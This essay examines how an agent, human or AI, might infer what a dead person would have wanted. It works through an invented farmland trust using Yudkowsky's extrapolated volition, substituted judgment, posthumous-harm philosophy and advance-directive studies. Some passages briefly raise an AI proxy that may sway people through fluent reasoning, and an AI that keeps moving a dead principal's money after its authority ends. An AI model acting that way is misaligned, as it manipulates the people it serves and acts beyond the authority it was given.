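# Inferring what one dead person would have wanted: extrapolated volition after death

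## What it means to extrapolate a dead person's wishes

Wills, trusts and charitable funds let people leave instructions for others to carry out after their death. The wording stays fixed while circumstances change, so an executor or trustee, or an AI system doing the same job, may eventually have to choose between following the words and working out what the dead person would want now. That is the person's *extrapolated volition*, meaning what they would want if specified things about them were different, such as what they knew or how long they had to reflect. The term comes from AI theory, but philosophers, judges and doctors had faced the problem long before.

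The *principal* is the person whose wishes are at stake. The *agent* is the human or AI that acts on the principal's instructions after the death, and the *stated instruction* is what the principal said or wrote.

### Marta's farmland

In an invented case, Marta dies at 70 and leaves a fund to an agent with one instruction, to buy farmland around her village and rent it to local families who will farm it. The agent does so. Thirty years later, salt has entered the groundwater and most crops fail. The agent could turn the land into wetland, or sell it and buy farmland elsewhere. Marta's grandson, whose firm would do the wetland work, argues for the wetland because he says his grandmother would have become a conservationist by now.

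Marta's instruction was to farm land in the village, but salt has made that land unfit for crops. Turning it into wetland would respect her choice of place but end the farming. The farming could continue on land elsewhere, but the village would lose it. A very literal agent could also keep letting the salted fields to families who will lose their crops, and cite her wording as justification.

Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is what Marta said, which the agent can mostly settle by reading, though words like "around" and "local" have their usual vagueness.

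Another is what she would want had she known about the salt. This keeps Marta as she was at 70, with all her attachments, and adds only that knowledge. It need not change anything she cares about, but she would have to rank things she never had to rank while the fields were good. Land in another district might please her if she mainly wanted people to go on farming, but it might not please her at all if she mainly wanted the land around the village to stay in common use.

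An agent could also ask what Marta would want after thirty more years of life. At 100 she would know about the salt, but she would also have lost friends, watched farms fail and perhaps argued with her grandson for years. Some of these experiences would only correct her beliefs, while others might permanently alter what she cared about, which is *value change*. The grandson's claim is about value change. He is saying that Marta would have become someone who would pick the wetland, not that she would have picked it at 70 if shown a groundwater report. An agent could think him wrong about that and still conclude that learning about the salt would have been enough for her to choose the wetland.

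### Volition and decision

The vocabulary comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an AI theorist's essay on what goal to give a very powerful AI. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Somebody who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has not really helped him.

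Yudkowsky describes Fred's mistake in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A. He will later wish he had chosen box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and box A was only his guess at it. If he had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

These are much the same complaint for a living Fred, but they differ for a dead principal, because disappointment and regret both require someone to open the box, and Marta never will. An agent who believes that letting salted fields fails her has to argue from the instruction's purpose or from what she would have chosen had she known. Nothing that happens later can confirm either claim the way Fred's reaction to opening the box would.

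Fewer remedies are also available once the person is dead. Yudkowsky lists several things a friend might do for Fred, but advising him to ask for box B, opening both boxes so he can look, and letting him make the mistake so he takes more care next time all require Fred to be alive. The friend could also hand him box B or quietly move the diamond into box A, and both have a counterpart in Marta's case. Handing him box B corresponds to departing from Marta's words to serve her purpose. Making the village fields farmable again, by drainage or a salt-tolerant crop, would be like moving the diamond, because it would satisfy both her words and her purpose. It also requires the fewest assumptions about Marta, so it is worth checking whether this is possible before extrapolating her wishes.

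In everyday life, the step from a person's decision to their volition is so short that people do not notice taking it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that contains only lemonade. If you bring the lemonade, you have imagined what your friend would want if they knew what was in the refrigerator, and acted on that.

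Yudkowsky's essay also applies the same words to a much larger extrapolation. He makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to consider moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. His answer might depend on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who gave it. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Similarly, an agent may be quite sure that Marta would not want the fund spent on a casino, even if it is quite unsure which scheme she would favour after thirty years.

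### Which parts of the formula fit one person

Yudkowsky's formula refers to what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". These three conditions make sense for a single person, and each requires something different.

*Knew more* means replacing the person's false beliefs with true ones and adding true beliefs they lacked, as in the case of the boxes. For Marta, this includes knowing about the salt and anything else that bears on the choice, such as how fast the salt is spreading and whether any local families still want to farm.

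*Thought faster* gives the person more thinking but no new facts. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a much simpler way. He stretches the phrase to cover thinking better as well as thinking for longer. Arbital recasts the condition more ambitiously, as the ability to consider more arguments. In its example, a long talk about what revenge does to societies could dissuade someone who wants revenge on a rival family. More thought changes only the plan in the first example but changes the aim in the second, so an agent who grants Marta "more thought" has to say whether it means a better way of doing what she wanted or an argument that she should have wanted something else.

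Under the condition *were more the people we wished we were*, a person's own standards correct their impulses. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates Steve and decides to kill him, rationalizing the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The example depends on seeing into Fred's mind, which Yudkowsky concedes people cannot do. It also relies on Fred's own wish to hate less. Similarly, if Marta had written that she was ashamed of favouring old village families over newcomers, that would be a reason to read "local" generously. Her grandson's opinion that a better woman would have cared more about birds would not be a reason to reinterpret her wishes, because that standard is his.

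The "coherent" in the title refers to strong agreement among the extrapolated wishes of many people. Yudkowsky needs this agreement because he is asking what an AI should do on behalf of all humanity. Marta's fund requires inferring only her wishes, so the condition doesn't apply. However, Yudkowsky suggests that one person's wishes may be much harder to predict than some wishes of a whole population, because the quirks of individual lives matter less in the aggregate.

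It is still unclear whether the extrapolation should include thirty more years of life. Yudkowsky describes the procedure as inserting new knowledge into a mind, having the person think for a year, and seeing what they believed after fifty years of growing up. The first is the question about the salt, and the last is the grandson's question with fifty years instead of thirty. Arbital's list for a single person consists of knowledge, arguments, and self-knowledge with some self-control, and does not include the mere passing of time. So an agent that says it is following Marta's extrapolated volition has not yet specified whether it means Marta with more knowledge or Marta after decades more of life.

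### Idealization and extrapolation

In an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish two ways of describing the better-placed person whose wishes the agent is trying to infer; a cleaned-up version of the essay followed in 2013. An *idealized* person is a version of the actual person with certain ideal features, perhaps perfect logic and unlimited speed of thought, and the description need not say how anyone would acquire them. An *extrapolated* person is what the actual person would be like after particular changes or experiences, and need not be ideal in any respect.

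"A fully informed Marta" is an idealization. It sounds exacting, but it leaves out how she took in the information and how it affected her. "Marta at 70, after an afternoon with the groundwater report" is an extrapolation with one short step. "Marta after thirty more years in the village" is also an extrapolation, but it takes many steps, and she might end up wiser, embittered, or controlled by whichever relative visited most. People who speak of what the dead "would have come to see" tend to present a forecast of a life as if it had the authority of an idealization.

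The older philosophical theories that Muehlhauser and Williamson review go back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a person's future good as what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything open to him. Such definitions have trouble accounting for reasons to seek information. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and has no such reason. Several philosophers therefore ask what the better-informed self would *advise* the actual self to do. A Marta who knew everything would never pay for a soil survey herself, but she might well advise her agent to get one, because the agent does not know how fast the salt is moving and may need the survey badly.

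In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky describes the simplest version of his procedure, which models how a person makes decisions, separates their values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with better ones and runs the decision again. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the procedure returns "water". He only supposes that values and beliefs can be separated this way, and adds that any accurate model of human decisions would be very messy. The separation is already difficult in Marta's one sentence, where "farmland around the village" reflects one or more values and an unspoken belief that the land would go on bearing crops. The agent has to decide which part is the belief before it can replace it.

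Muehlhauser and Williamson also point out that a theory that *defines* what is good for a person must give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky intends extrapolation only as a way to find out what is good for a person, so it needs only to be reasonably accurate. An agent in Marta's position is better off with this more modest aim, because it is estimating what a particular woman would have wanted. The estimate can be rough, and in some cases there may be too little evidence to make one.

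### What death changes

Courts and hospitals have faced the same problem longest, and they use a rule called *substituted judgment*. Under this rule, when someone cannot decide for themselves, a *surrogate*, usually a relative, should make the decision that person would have made. Croucher (2009), in *‘An Interventionist, Paternalistic Jurisdiction’?*, traces the rule to 1816, when Lord Eldon, the English Lord Chancellor, said that a court could use a mentally ill person's estate to provide for relatives if that person would probably have provided for them.

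Substituted judgment changes only one thing about the patient, the capacity to decide. According to *Empirical fallacies in the debate on substituted judgment* (2014), the surrogate should make the decision that the patient would have made "had he or she been competent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* adds that the surrogate reconstructs the patient's wishes for the circumstances at hand, so present facts count. Applied to Marta, this is close to asking what she would want had she known about the salt. It does not justify imagining another thirty years of life for her.

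Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, report that most clinical ethicists have at some point asked, "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" For a patient who lost consciousness last week, "right now" has one meaning, so clinical practice can hide the ambiguity. For Marta, the phrase could mean the woman of 70, told today what has happened since, or a woman of 100 who has lived through it.

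The law has come closer than medicine to inferring the wishes of the dead. Australian courts can make a *statutory will* for a person who lacks the capacity to make one. Croucher describes the case of Maria Korp, who lay in a coma in 2005 after someone had strangled her and left her in the boot of her car. Her will left everything to her husband, who had been charged with attempting to murder her. Croucher asks whether benefiting him wouldn't have been the last thing she wanted. As with the salt, one fact is enough to make the point, without imagining a change in Korp's values. But Korp was still alive and the fact was only months old, whereas Marta's agent has to account for thirty years.

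Much of what keeps surrogates careful depends on the person being alive. Someone can still inform a living person and ask what they want. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend should stop where the other person would no longer readily agree, and a living person can say when that point has come. A living person may also recover, and Croucher quotes Lord Eldon's concern that a patient who did so should find his estate as nearly as possible as he had left it. That gave the court a reason to alter little and to remember that the owner might one day inspect the accounts. Marta is dead and will not get her land back, so her surrogates don't have that reason to be careful.

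Judges strayed from a person's own wishes even when that person might recover and object. Critics cited by Croucher say that Eldon claimed to enter the mind of a particular man but described a generic, reasonable one who liked giving money to his family. By one account, the courts would not even hear evidence of how a miser would have spent his surplus. An agent acting for the dead has even less to restrain it, because the dead cannot object.

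Death also removes part of the justification. Eldon argued partly that the patient himself would benefit, because he would find it more agreeable if his brothers and sisters did not become beggars. Marta can no longer find any outcome agreeable or disappointing. When medical surrogates know too little to reconstruct a patient's choice, they usually turn to the patient's best interests. That is also little help here, because the generic interests that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes are comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of abilities, which are of no use to the dead.

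Death removes one difficulty in interpreting a person's earlier wishes. Someone who wrote that she would rather die than live with dementia may, once she has it, enjoy her garden and her music. Surrogates must then weigh her earlier wishes against a life she seems to want. Marta is dead, so she has no new pleasures that could conflict with her instruction. In this respect the dead resemble permanently unconscious patients, whose present interests cannot differ from their earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such patients among the cases best suited to substituted judgment.

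Arbital proposes that a world-shaping AI should extrapolate the wishes of the living only, because this is a simple boundary that includes everyone now in the political process. The living can choose to include the dead physicist Leo Szilard later if they think it fair, and if they do not, he cannot object. This is a reasonable way to avoid quarrels over who gets a say, but the argument does not transfer to an agent who has accepted a dead woman's money on her terms. That agent should take more care because she can never complain, since her complaint would have been the best evidence that the agent had misread her.

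She can't add anything to the record now either. The agent may still find a letter in a drawer, or a neighbour who remembers a conversation, but any such evidence dates from before her death, and none of it takes the salt into account unless she happened to foresee it. The grandson is instead guessing what she would have wanted had she lived to 100. His firm would get the work, but he may still be right.

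## Decide whether to go beyond what the person said

When the salt reaches Marta's fields, her agent can follow the stated instruction, extend it or stop. Following it means continuing to rent out the village land. Extending it means acting on an estimate of what she would want now, perhaps by buying farmland in another district. Stopping means leaving the money unspent and asking a court or other authority what should happen to it. The agent has to choose among these before estimating what Marta would want, because even a good estimate is useless if the agent isn't entitled to act on it.

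Surrogates for living patients face a similar choice. According to *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007), the medical debate centres on whether a surrogate should carry out a decision the patient made while competent, make the decision the patient would make now if competent, or do whatever best protects the patient's interests. The last option doesn't help Marta's agent, so it has to stop if it can neither follow her words nor extend them.

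### Reasons to extend and reasons not to

People give instructions to bring something about, and they choose their words based on what they believe at the time. Marta asked for farmland around the village when that land grew crops. An agent that keeps renting out the salted fields achieves nothing she wanted. It isn't being neutral either, because it knows about the salt and chooses to ignore it.

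Better drafting would help only a little, since nobody can foresee thirty years of problems. Written medical directives usually cover a much shorter period and a narrower range of events, yet they still often fail to anticipate what happens. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* describes a study of 477 patients who died in intensive care at a German university hospital in 2010 and 2011. Only 13% had a directive, and clinicians set half of those aside because the patient's condition did not match the one the directive described.

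The same study also gives a reason not to go beyond what the person said. A later review of the medical records found that 89% of the patients with directives did meet the conditions they had written down. There were only about sixty such patients, and the reviewers were also interpreting vague wording. Still, the clinicians apparently set aside many instructions that applied. Whoever judges that an instruction doesn't cover the situation gains more freedom to act.

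Marta could also have written "or whatever else helps the village", but she didn't. Perhaps it never occurred to her. But some people word a gift narrowly because they distrust whoever will be in charge later, and an agent that infers a broader purpose takes away the protection they wanted. In Marta's case, a relative whose firm would get the work is already proposing one. People deciding today whether to leave money for a village will also be less inclined to do it if agents treat such instructions as suggestions.

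The case for going beyond the principal's words is strongest when following them would defeat something she plainly wanted, as it would if families planted crops in salty ground. The case is much weaker when the instruction still works. If the groundwater had stayed fresh and the grandson had asked for a wetland anyway, arguing that Marta would have come to want one, an agent who agreed would be overruling a workable plan based only on a prediction about her.

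### Whether a hypothetical choice deserves the respect of a real one

The usual defence of extending is that it respects self-determination. On this view, Marta had the right to decide what happened to her money, and the agent lets her go on exercising that right by working out what she would decide now. Medical ethicists commonly defend substituted judgment in this way. In *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, Broström and Johansson (2007) argue that the defence fails. They go through the reasons for letting people make their own choices and ask whether each still applies when nobody has made a choice.

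Some of the reasons for letting people make their own decisions do not apply to guessing what they would have decided. Many people enjoy making their own decisions, but an unconscious patient cannot enjoy this, and a confused patient's feelings depend on what she wants now, not on what she would want if her mind were clear. Parents let children choose so that they learn to choose well, but that is no reason to act on a guess about someone who will never choose again. People may also gain something from being responsible for their own decisions, but imagining that someone would have made a decision does not make them responsible for it. Broström and Johansson conclude that the responsibility lies with the surrogate. So if Marta's agent sells the village land, the agent is responsible for the sale, even if it sincerely believes that she would have agreed.

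A more promising reason is that people usually know best what is good for them, sometimes without being able to explain how, as when a feeling of unease keeps someone out of danger. But this is a practical reason to ask the person, because asking works better than the alternatives. A surrogate can't ask, so she has to guess what a well-placed version of the patient would choose. Broström and Johansson point out that this may be no easier than working out directly what would be good for the patient. Marta, too, had this knowledge about herself, and what remains of it is what she said and did. The agent should take that evidence seriously, but its inferences don't have her authority.

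Broström and Johansson are willing to grant that making one's own decisions is good in itself, but they want an argument that acting on a hypothetical decision achieves the same good. Something close to a good thing can be worthless. For example, singing almost in tune is often unbearable, even though singing in tune may be lovely. They also consider a patient who is able to decide, but whose doctor doesn't ask her and does what she would have chosen. Most people would call this paternalism, which is supposed to be the opposite of respecting her autonomy.

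That example is less decisive for Marta. The doctor does wrong largely because he could have asked, and Marta's agent cannot ask her. So a guess might still have some value when the agent has nothing else to go on. But Broström and Johansson claim only that anyone who treats the guess as a weaker form of the person's own choice has the burden of proof, and that seems right.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks we owe respect to people's choices because free and rational people have the authority to make demands of one another. An unconscious patient makes no demands, but Marta made one while she was alive, about the farmland around the village. On Darwall's view, the agent may therefore owe her stated instruction a kind of respect that it could not owe to any wish it inferred.

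An agent may still have reason to consider what the principal would have wanted. Broström and Johansson sketch several other grounds for substituted judgment, some of which apply to the dead better than others.

One account is that the surrogate's real aim is the patient's good, and that asking what the patient would choose keeps that good personal. Surrogates who set out to do "what's best" tend to fall back on their own tastes or on society's. This account doesn't describe the agent's aim well in Marta's case, since she has few interests left, if any. Asking what she would choose is still a good working habit, because it stops the agent from spending her fund as any sensible foundation would.

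Another is honour. Broström and Johansson compare choosing the music for your own wedding with choosing a hymn for somebody's funeral because the dead person would have liked it. The couple are running their own lives, while the mourners are commemorating someone, which they can do whether or not the dead have rights or interests. Honour suits the dead best, because the funeral example is about them. But it doesn't tell the agent very much, since an agent could honour Marta by keeping to her words or by saving her purpose, and the difference matters more with a large fund than with a hymn.

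The remaining suggestion is that relationships continue after people lose the capacities on which those relationships began. People still treat a friend as someone with a say after she loses the ability to speak, and friendship may depend on a tacit understanding that they will. That could explain what Marta's sister owes her, but it explains less about what she is owed by a bank's trust department or an AI system that never knew her.

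Broström and Johansson notice that these grounds also require less precision. If the point is to honour someone, decent evidence for the choice may be enough, and avoiding something the person would never have done may matter more than finding exactly what they would have done. Marta's agent may never know whether she would have preferred the wetland or land elsewhere, but it can be fairly sure that neither would be as bad a mistake as a casino.

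### What the agent loses when nobody can object

Yudkowsky thinks helpful friends should not extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, because people are bad at working out what others would want and are strongly inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks that settles the matter, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition over Fred's protests. He allows exceptions, such as parents with children.

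An experiment shows what this veto does in practice. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen people in Singapore, all over forty, to train an AI system to speak for them if they lost the capacity to decide. The system ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Each participant described what they valued and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. For each of five imagined illnesses, they recorded whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the system's recommendation and its reasons.

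Participants said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those 65, the system had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant changed their mind after reading its reasoning. Before participants read the reasoning, their choice matched the system's in only 56 cases, about 75%.

Participants rejected the system's recommendation in ten of the nineteen mismatches and accepted it in nine. In those nine, the recommendation may have reflected what the person wanted better than their first answer did. It is equally possible that a fluent explanation persuaded some of them to give up what they wanted, and Sim and colleagues remark on the system's influence. The participants could at least reject a recommendation, whereas an agent acting for the dead would have gone ahead in all nineteen cases, and nobody could have told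 it which ten were wrong.

This makes the limit more necessary but also harder to apply. If you predict that a living friend would agree, you can check by asking them. Marta can't be asked, so "she would readily agree" is just another prediction, made by the same agent from the same evidence. An agent that wrongly believes she loved wildlife will also wrongly believe that she'd be happy with the wetland if someone explained it to her.

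The limit still has some use if the agent imagines a particular conversation, such as telling Marta at 70 that salt had ruined the village fields and that the same money would buy good land twenty miles away. She might say yes or no, but she would understand at once. If she would need years of argument and experience to see the point of a proposal, the agent has gone beyond what Yudkowsky thinks a human can usually do on someone's behalf.

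He doesn't apply this limit to the very powerful AI his essay is about, and warns that "different precautions apply". He thinks a genie would be no help to Fred if it explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing. But he imagines an AI with something like a complete readout of Fred's brain. An AI system managing Marta's fund has only her letters and her neighbours' memories. Its position is much closer to the friend's than to the genie's, so it should accept the friend's limit.

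### Whether there is anyone left to serve

An agent that extends Marta's instruction says it does so for her sake. That makes sense only if something that happens now can be good or bad for her. As Franchitti recounts in *I Owe It to Her*, the philosopher George Pitcher asked how anyone could wrong the dead when they are "so much dust".

In a 1984 article, Pitcher answers that the victim is the person who was alive before the death, whom he calls the ante-mortem person. Hauskeller (2017) explains that Pitcher begins with wronging the dead, which is less controversial than harming them, and with the example of a promise. Pitcher's rough definition of harm, quoted in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, is that an event harms people if it goes against something important that they want or have an interest in. On this view, if a woman built her life around her business and it fails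 after her death, the failure harms her as she was before she died.

Joel Feinberg defended a similar view at the same time. He distinguished fulfilling a desire, which happens when the desired thing comes about, from satisfying it, which happens when the person feels content. Only satisfaction requires the person to be alive. Marta wanted local families to farm, and that desire can be fulfilled or not without her ever hearing of it.

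Opponents reply that harm means a change for the worse in a person's body or mind, and that the living Marta undergoes no such change when her fund fails thirty years later. Another problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the timing puzzle, is when the harm takes place. It seems odd to say that it happens after her death, when there is nobody to harm, and just as odd to say that it happens before the event that causes it. Philosophy Now calls Pitcher's definition "false and useless".

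James Stacey Taylor goes furthest in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, where he defends what he calls "full-blooded Epicureanism". Epicurus held that neither death nor anything after it can harm the dead, because they don't suffer from it. If he was right, an agent who spends Marta's money on a casino may cheat the village but doesn't harm Marta.

David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) tries to show that holding this position requires giving up more than it seems to. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's notice of the book (2019), he first argues that an act can wrongfully harm living people without affecting anything they experience, as when someone spreads vicious lies about you that you never hear. He then claims that if such unfelt harm is possible, frustrating a person's desires is one way to inflict it, and that if this is so, an act can still harm a person after they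 have died. Travis Timmerman, in a review, identifies the middle step with what Boonin calls the Desire Satisfaction Principle.

A critic could reject that step and say that the lies harm you because a good reputation is valuable in itself, whatever you want. But a reputation can also suffer after death, so this critic may end up agreeing with Boonin for a different reason. The simplest way to resist the conclusion is to deny that the lies harm you in the first place, as some philosophers do. Many people will find this denial harder to accept than the idea of harm after death.

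If Pitcher and Boonin are right, the desires a person *had* still matter. Marta wanted families to farm, and the agent frustrates that desire if it keeps renting out ruined fields. If extending her instruction is the way to fulfil the desire, their views support extending it. The inferred wish matters here only because it helps the agent find out what would serve a wish Marta really held, just as box B would serve Fred's wish for a diamond.

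The grandson claims that after thirty more years Marta would have wanted a wetland. She never wanted one, so refusing to make one frustrates no desire of hers. On a view like Pitcher's, the forecast alone gives the agent no reason to make one, even if it is correct. The agent can still consider desires that Marta had without noticing, which differ from desires she would have acquired later. She may never have thought about casinos and still have had an attitude that ruled them out.

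The agent has two ways to give weight to a wish Marta never held. First, she might have held a more general wish that her fund follow her own best judgment wherever it led. Acting on the hypothetical wish would then serve an actual one, but the agent needs evidence that she had the general wish. Second, the agent could adopt a theory like the one Sidgwick considered, on which a person's good is what they would desire with accurate foresight. It would then have to argue that it can still promote Marta's good after her death, and explain why thirty years of change count as better foresight.

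Even if Taylor is right, the agent still has reasons to keep to what Marta wanted. Local families depend on the fund, the agent accepted the money on conditions, and living people want to know that their own instructions will have some effect. These reasons support following her stated instruction and its evident purpose, but it's hard to see how any of them supports following a wish that nobody had or heard of.

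### How much latitude people want to give

Much depends on whether the principal wanted the agent to extrapolate, so it helps to know what people say when asked. The evidence comes from patients, or from people imagining that they are patients.

For *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis continued or stopped if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% wanted to give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

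So a majority would allow some departure from their words, but the two largest groups were at opposite extremes. An agent who always obeyed the instruction, or always went beyond it, would fail either the patients who wanted flexibility or the 39% who wanted their words followed exactly. The medical instruction itself doesn't show which group a patient belongs to, so somebody has to ask while the patient can still answer.

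Older and sicker patients seem more willing to hand the decision over. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, analysed data from two American hospital studies. They found that 70.8% of 513 older inpatients and 78.0% of 646 seriously ill inpatients would rather have their family and physician decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preferences followed. Patients who had a surrogate were more likely to prefer this, as were those who did not want resuscitation. Kim and Kjervik (2005), in *Deferred decision making*, report 77% among 362 seriously ill patients in pain, but they used data from the same research programme, so this may not be independent confirmation.

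These high figures support extrapolation less than they appear to, because the patients were choosing who should decide. Some may have trusted their families to work out what they would want, while others may have wanted them to do whatever the family could live with afterwards. The patients would also still be alive when the decisions were made, and their families could see their condition. For Marta, the closest equivalent would be to let her family decide about the fund, but her grandson stands to make money from the decision.

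In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives* (2024), Toomey, Lewis and colleagues found that people treat their own earlier words differently from other people's. They surveyed 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51. Each participant considered either themselves, their best friend or a stranger called Robin, and stated or learned whether that person would want treatment for a dangerous illness after losing much of their mental ability. Participants then watched a thirty-second nature video, meant to suggest the passing of time, and read that the person, now in their seventies with Alzheimer's, was asking for the opposite.

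When the patient was the participant's own future self, 46% upheld an earlier wish for treatment and 41% upheld an earlier refusal. When the patient was a friend or a stranger, 36 to 37% upheld the wish for treatment and 22 to 23% upheld the refusal. Participants were also more willing to believe that another person with dementia was still their "true self" than that they themselves would be.

Marta is not asking for anything new, so the conflict in these stories doesn't arise for her. But people may still be quicker to set aside another person's earlier words than their own in cases like hers. If so, an agent should be suspicious of its own feeling that Marta wouldn't mind. This is only a possibility. The participants were imagining someone visibly happy or unhappy, The Psychologist notes that the sample was not representative even of Americans, and fewer than half of the participants upheld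 the earlier wish even for themselves.

Stating explicitly how an instruction should be read makes people somewhat more willing to follow it. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* describes a German survey about a directive that refused treatment, including antibiotics for pneumonia, once the writer could no longer recognize their family. A quarter of respondents were unwilling to follow it. When one more sentence specified that the directive should apply even if the patient appeared content, that share fell by about a third, to 16.3%. Marta could have added similar wording, such as "even if better land is for sale elsewhere".

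### Permission that the agent has to infer

Yudkowsky's formula has a clause for this, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means that a person's volition should draw only on the desires and traits the person would want it to draw on. We first ask whether Fred wants a particular desire included, and then what his volition favours. For Marta, we might ask whether she would want her fondness for the old village families to count, or whether she would want anyone to consider what she might have become by 100.

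If she said how to infer her wishes, the agent can use her answer. If she didn't, the agent has to infer what she would have said. It needs a method for that, and deciding whether she would have approved of the method takes another inference, and so on. An agent that requires her permission for every step therefore can't start.

Yudkowsky wants the procedure to be consistent under reflection, so that an agent that uses the method to choose a method ends up with the same one. This would end the regress, but it doesn't tell the agent which method to choose, because more than one can pass the test. If the agent reads Marta strictly, as a woman who meant exactly what she wrote, it will conclude that she would want a strict reading. If it pictures her at 100, mellow and open-minded after thirty more years, it may conclude that she might well be glad somebody had used their imagination.

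The agent therefore needs a starting point that it did not infer by the method in question. This could be something Marta said or did that bears on how others should interpret her wishes. If she once complained that a relative's executors had been "too clever" with his will, that is better evidence than any amount of reflection by an imagined Marta. Without such evidence, the agent has to start from a default rule that applies to anyone who takes on the job.

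### Authority after the principal's death

The law supplies some of these defaults. In law, "agent" has a narrower meaning than it does here. It refers to someone who acts under the authority and control of another person, called the principal. In common-law countries, that authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies. So does a power of attorney, even the durable kind that continues after someone loses mental capacity. The law often protects an agent who carries on in good faith after the death, but only until the agent learns of it.

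An AI system that had paid Marta's bills and managed her accounts could keep moving money after she died, because it would still have access to the accounts even though its legal authority had ended. If she wants it to go on buying farmland for thirty years, she needs a legal arrangement that operates after her death. A will appoints an executor, but an executor mainly settles the estate and distributes it. For a fund that lasts decades, she needs a trust or something similar, such as a charitable foundation.

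A trustee holds the property and must use it on the terms of the trust. AI systems generally can't hold property in their own right, so a person or company would have to be the trustee and use the AI system for the work. Some participants interviewed by Sim and colleagues imagined a similar arrangement for medical decisions, with an AI proxy that speaks for the patient while a human signs off. Others wanted something closer to a legal proxy that would defend their wishes if relatives disagreed. But they were thinking about incapacity, when doctors still have a living patient to protect. In Singapore, doctors making resuscitation decisions need not follow the patient's written plan or appointed proxy.

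A trustee can usually depart from the wording of a trust only if the document or a court allows it. A court can, for instance, redirect a failed charitable gift to a similar purpose under the doctrine of *cy-près*. Marta can therefore avoid the regress in practice by stating in her trust deed whether the trustee may sell the village land, in what circumstances, and whether "what Marta would have wanted" is a permissible reason.

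### If she forbade it, allowed it or never mentioned it

Suppose Marta wrote that the fund must buy land in the village and nowhere else, whatever anyone says she would have wanted. The agent should follow her words for as long as it can and stop when it can't. It shouldn't drop the prohibition because it suspects a better-informed Marta would have, since she wrote that sentence to rule out this argument. It may read ordinary words sensibly and look for a way to drain the salt. It may also refuse to rent ruined fields to families who would lose everything. That refusal doesn't depend on a theory about Marta, because a helper need not help in ways that conflict with his own ethics, as Yudkowsky says of himself.

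If Marta allowed the agent to go beyond her words, the agent has to check how much she permitted. "Adapt this if conditions change" covers the salt but doesn't obviously cover a forecast of how she would have changed. "Let my sister decide" gives the decision to her sister, and the agent shouldn't replace it with its own estimate of what Marta would have chosen, even if it believes the estimate is better. Permission to do "whatever I would want by then" comes closest to what the grandson needs, though he would still have to show that his forecast was right.

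Most principals will have said nothing either way. In medicine, such a gap is often a reason to infer what the patient would have wanted. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology*, for example, requires a patient's representative to follow the patient's presumed will in situations the patient did not foresee. That makes sense when someone must act soon and the patient is still alive to benefit. But Marta's agent can usually leave the money in the bank for a while.

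Her silence therefore justifies going only slightly beyond what she said. The agent may correct a factual mistake that would defeat something Marta really wanted, provided the legal terms allow it and she would have seen the point at once. Buying farmland elsewhere could be justified if her letters show that she cared more about people farming than about the village. If they show the opposite, or if she left no letters, the agent should ask a court before selling anything.

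## Write down the exact hypothetical question

Suppose Marta's agent may go slightly beyond her words and wants to know what she would have chosen. Before looking for evidence, it has to decide exactly what it is asking, because "what would she have wanted?" can mean several different questions. Each one imagines a Marta who differs in some way from the woman who died, and the answer depends on what the agent changes about her and what it keeps the same. The *hypothetical question* is the full wording that specifies those choices.

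People rarely notice these choices in conversation. If a guest leaves before dessert and the host says "she'd have loved this cake", nobody asks whether the imagined guest is still hungry. Marta's agent has far more of these choices to make, because it has to account for thirty years and a ruined water table.

### What substituted judgment leaves open

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen argue in *What the patient would have decided* (2007) that the medical rule of substituted judgment has the same gap. The rule does not specify how competent the surrogate should imagine the patient to be. Broström's summary of the argument also lists the patient's beliefs, values, commitments, emotions, mood and external situation among the missing details, any of which could change the decision.

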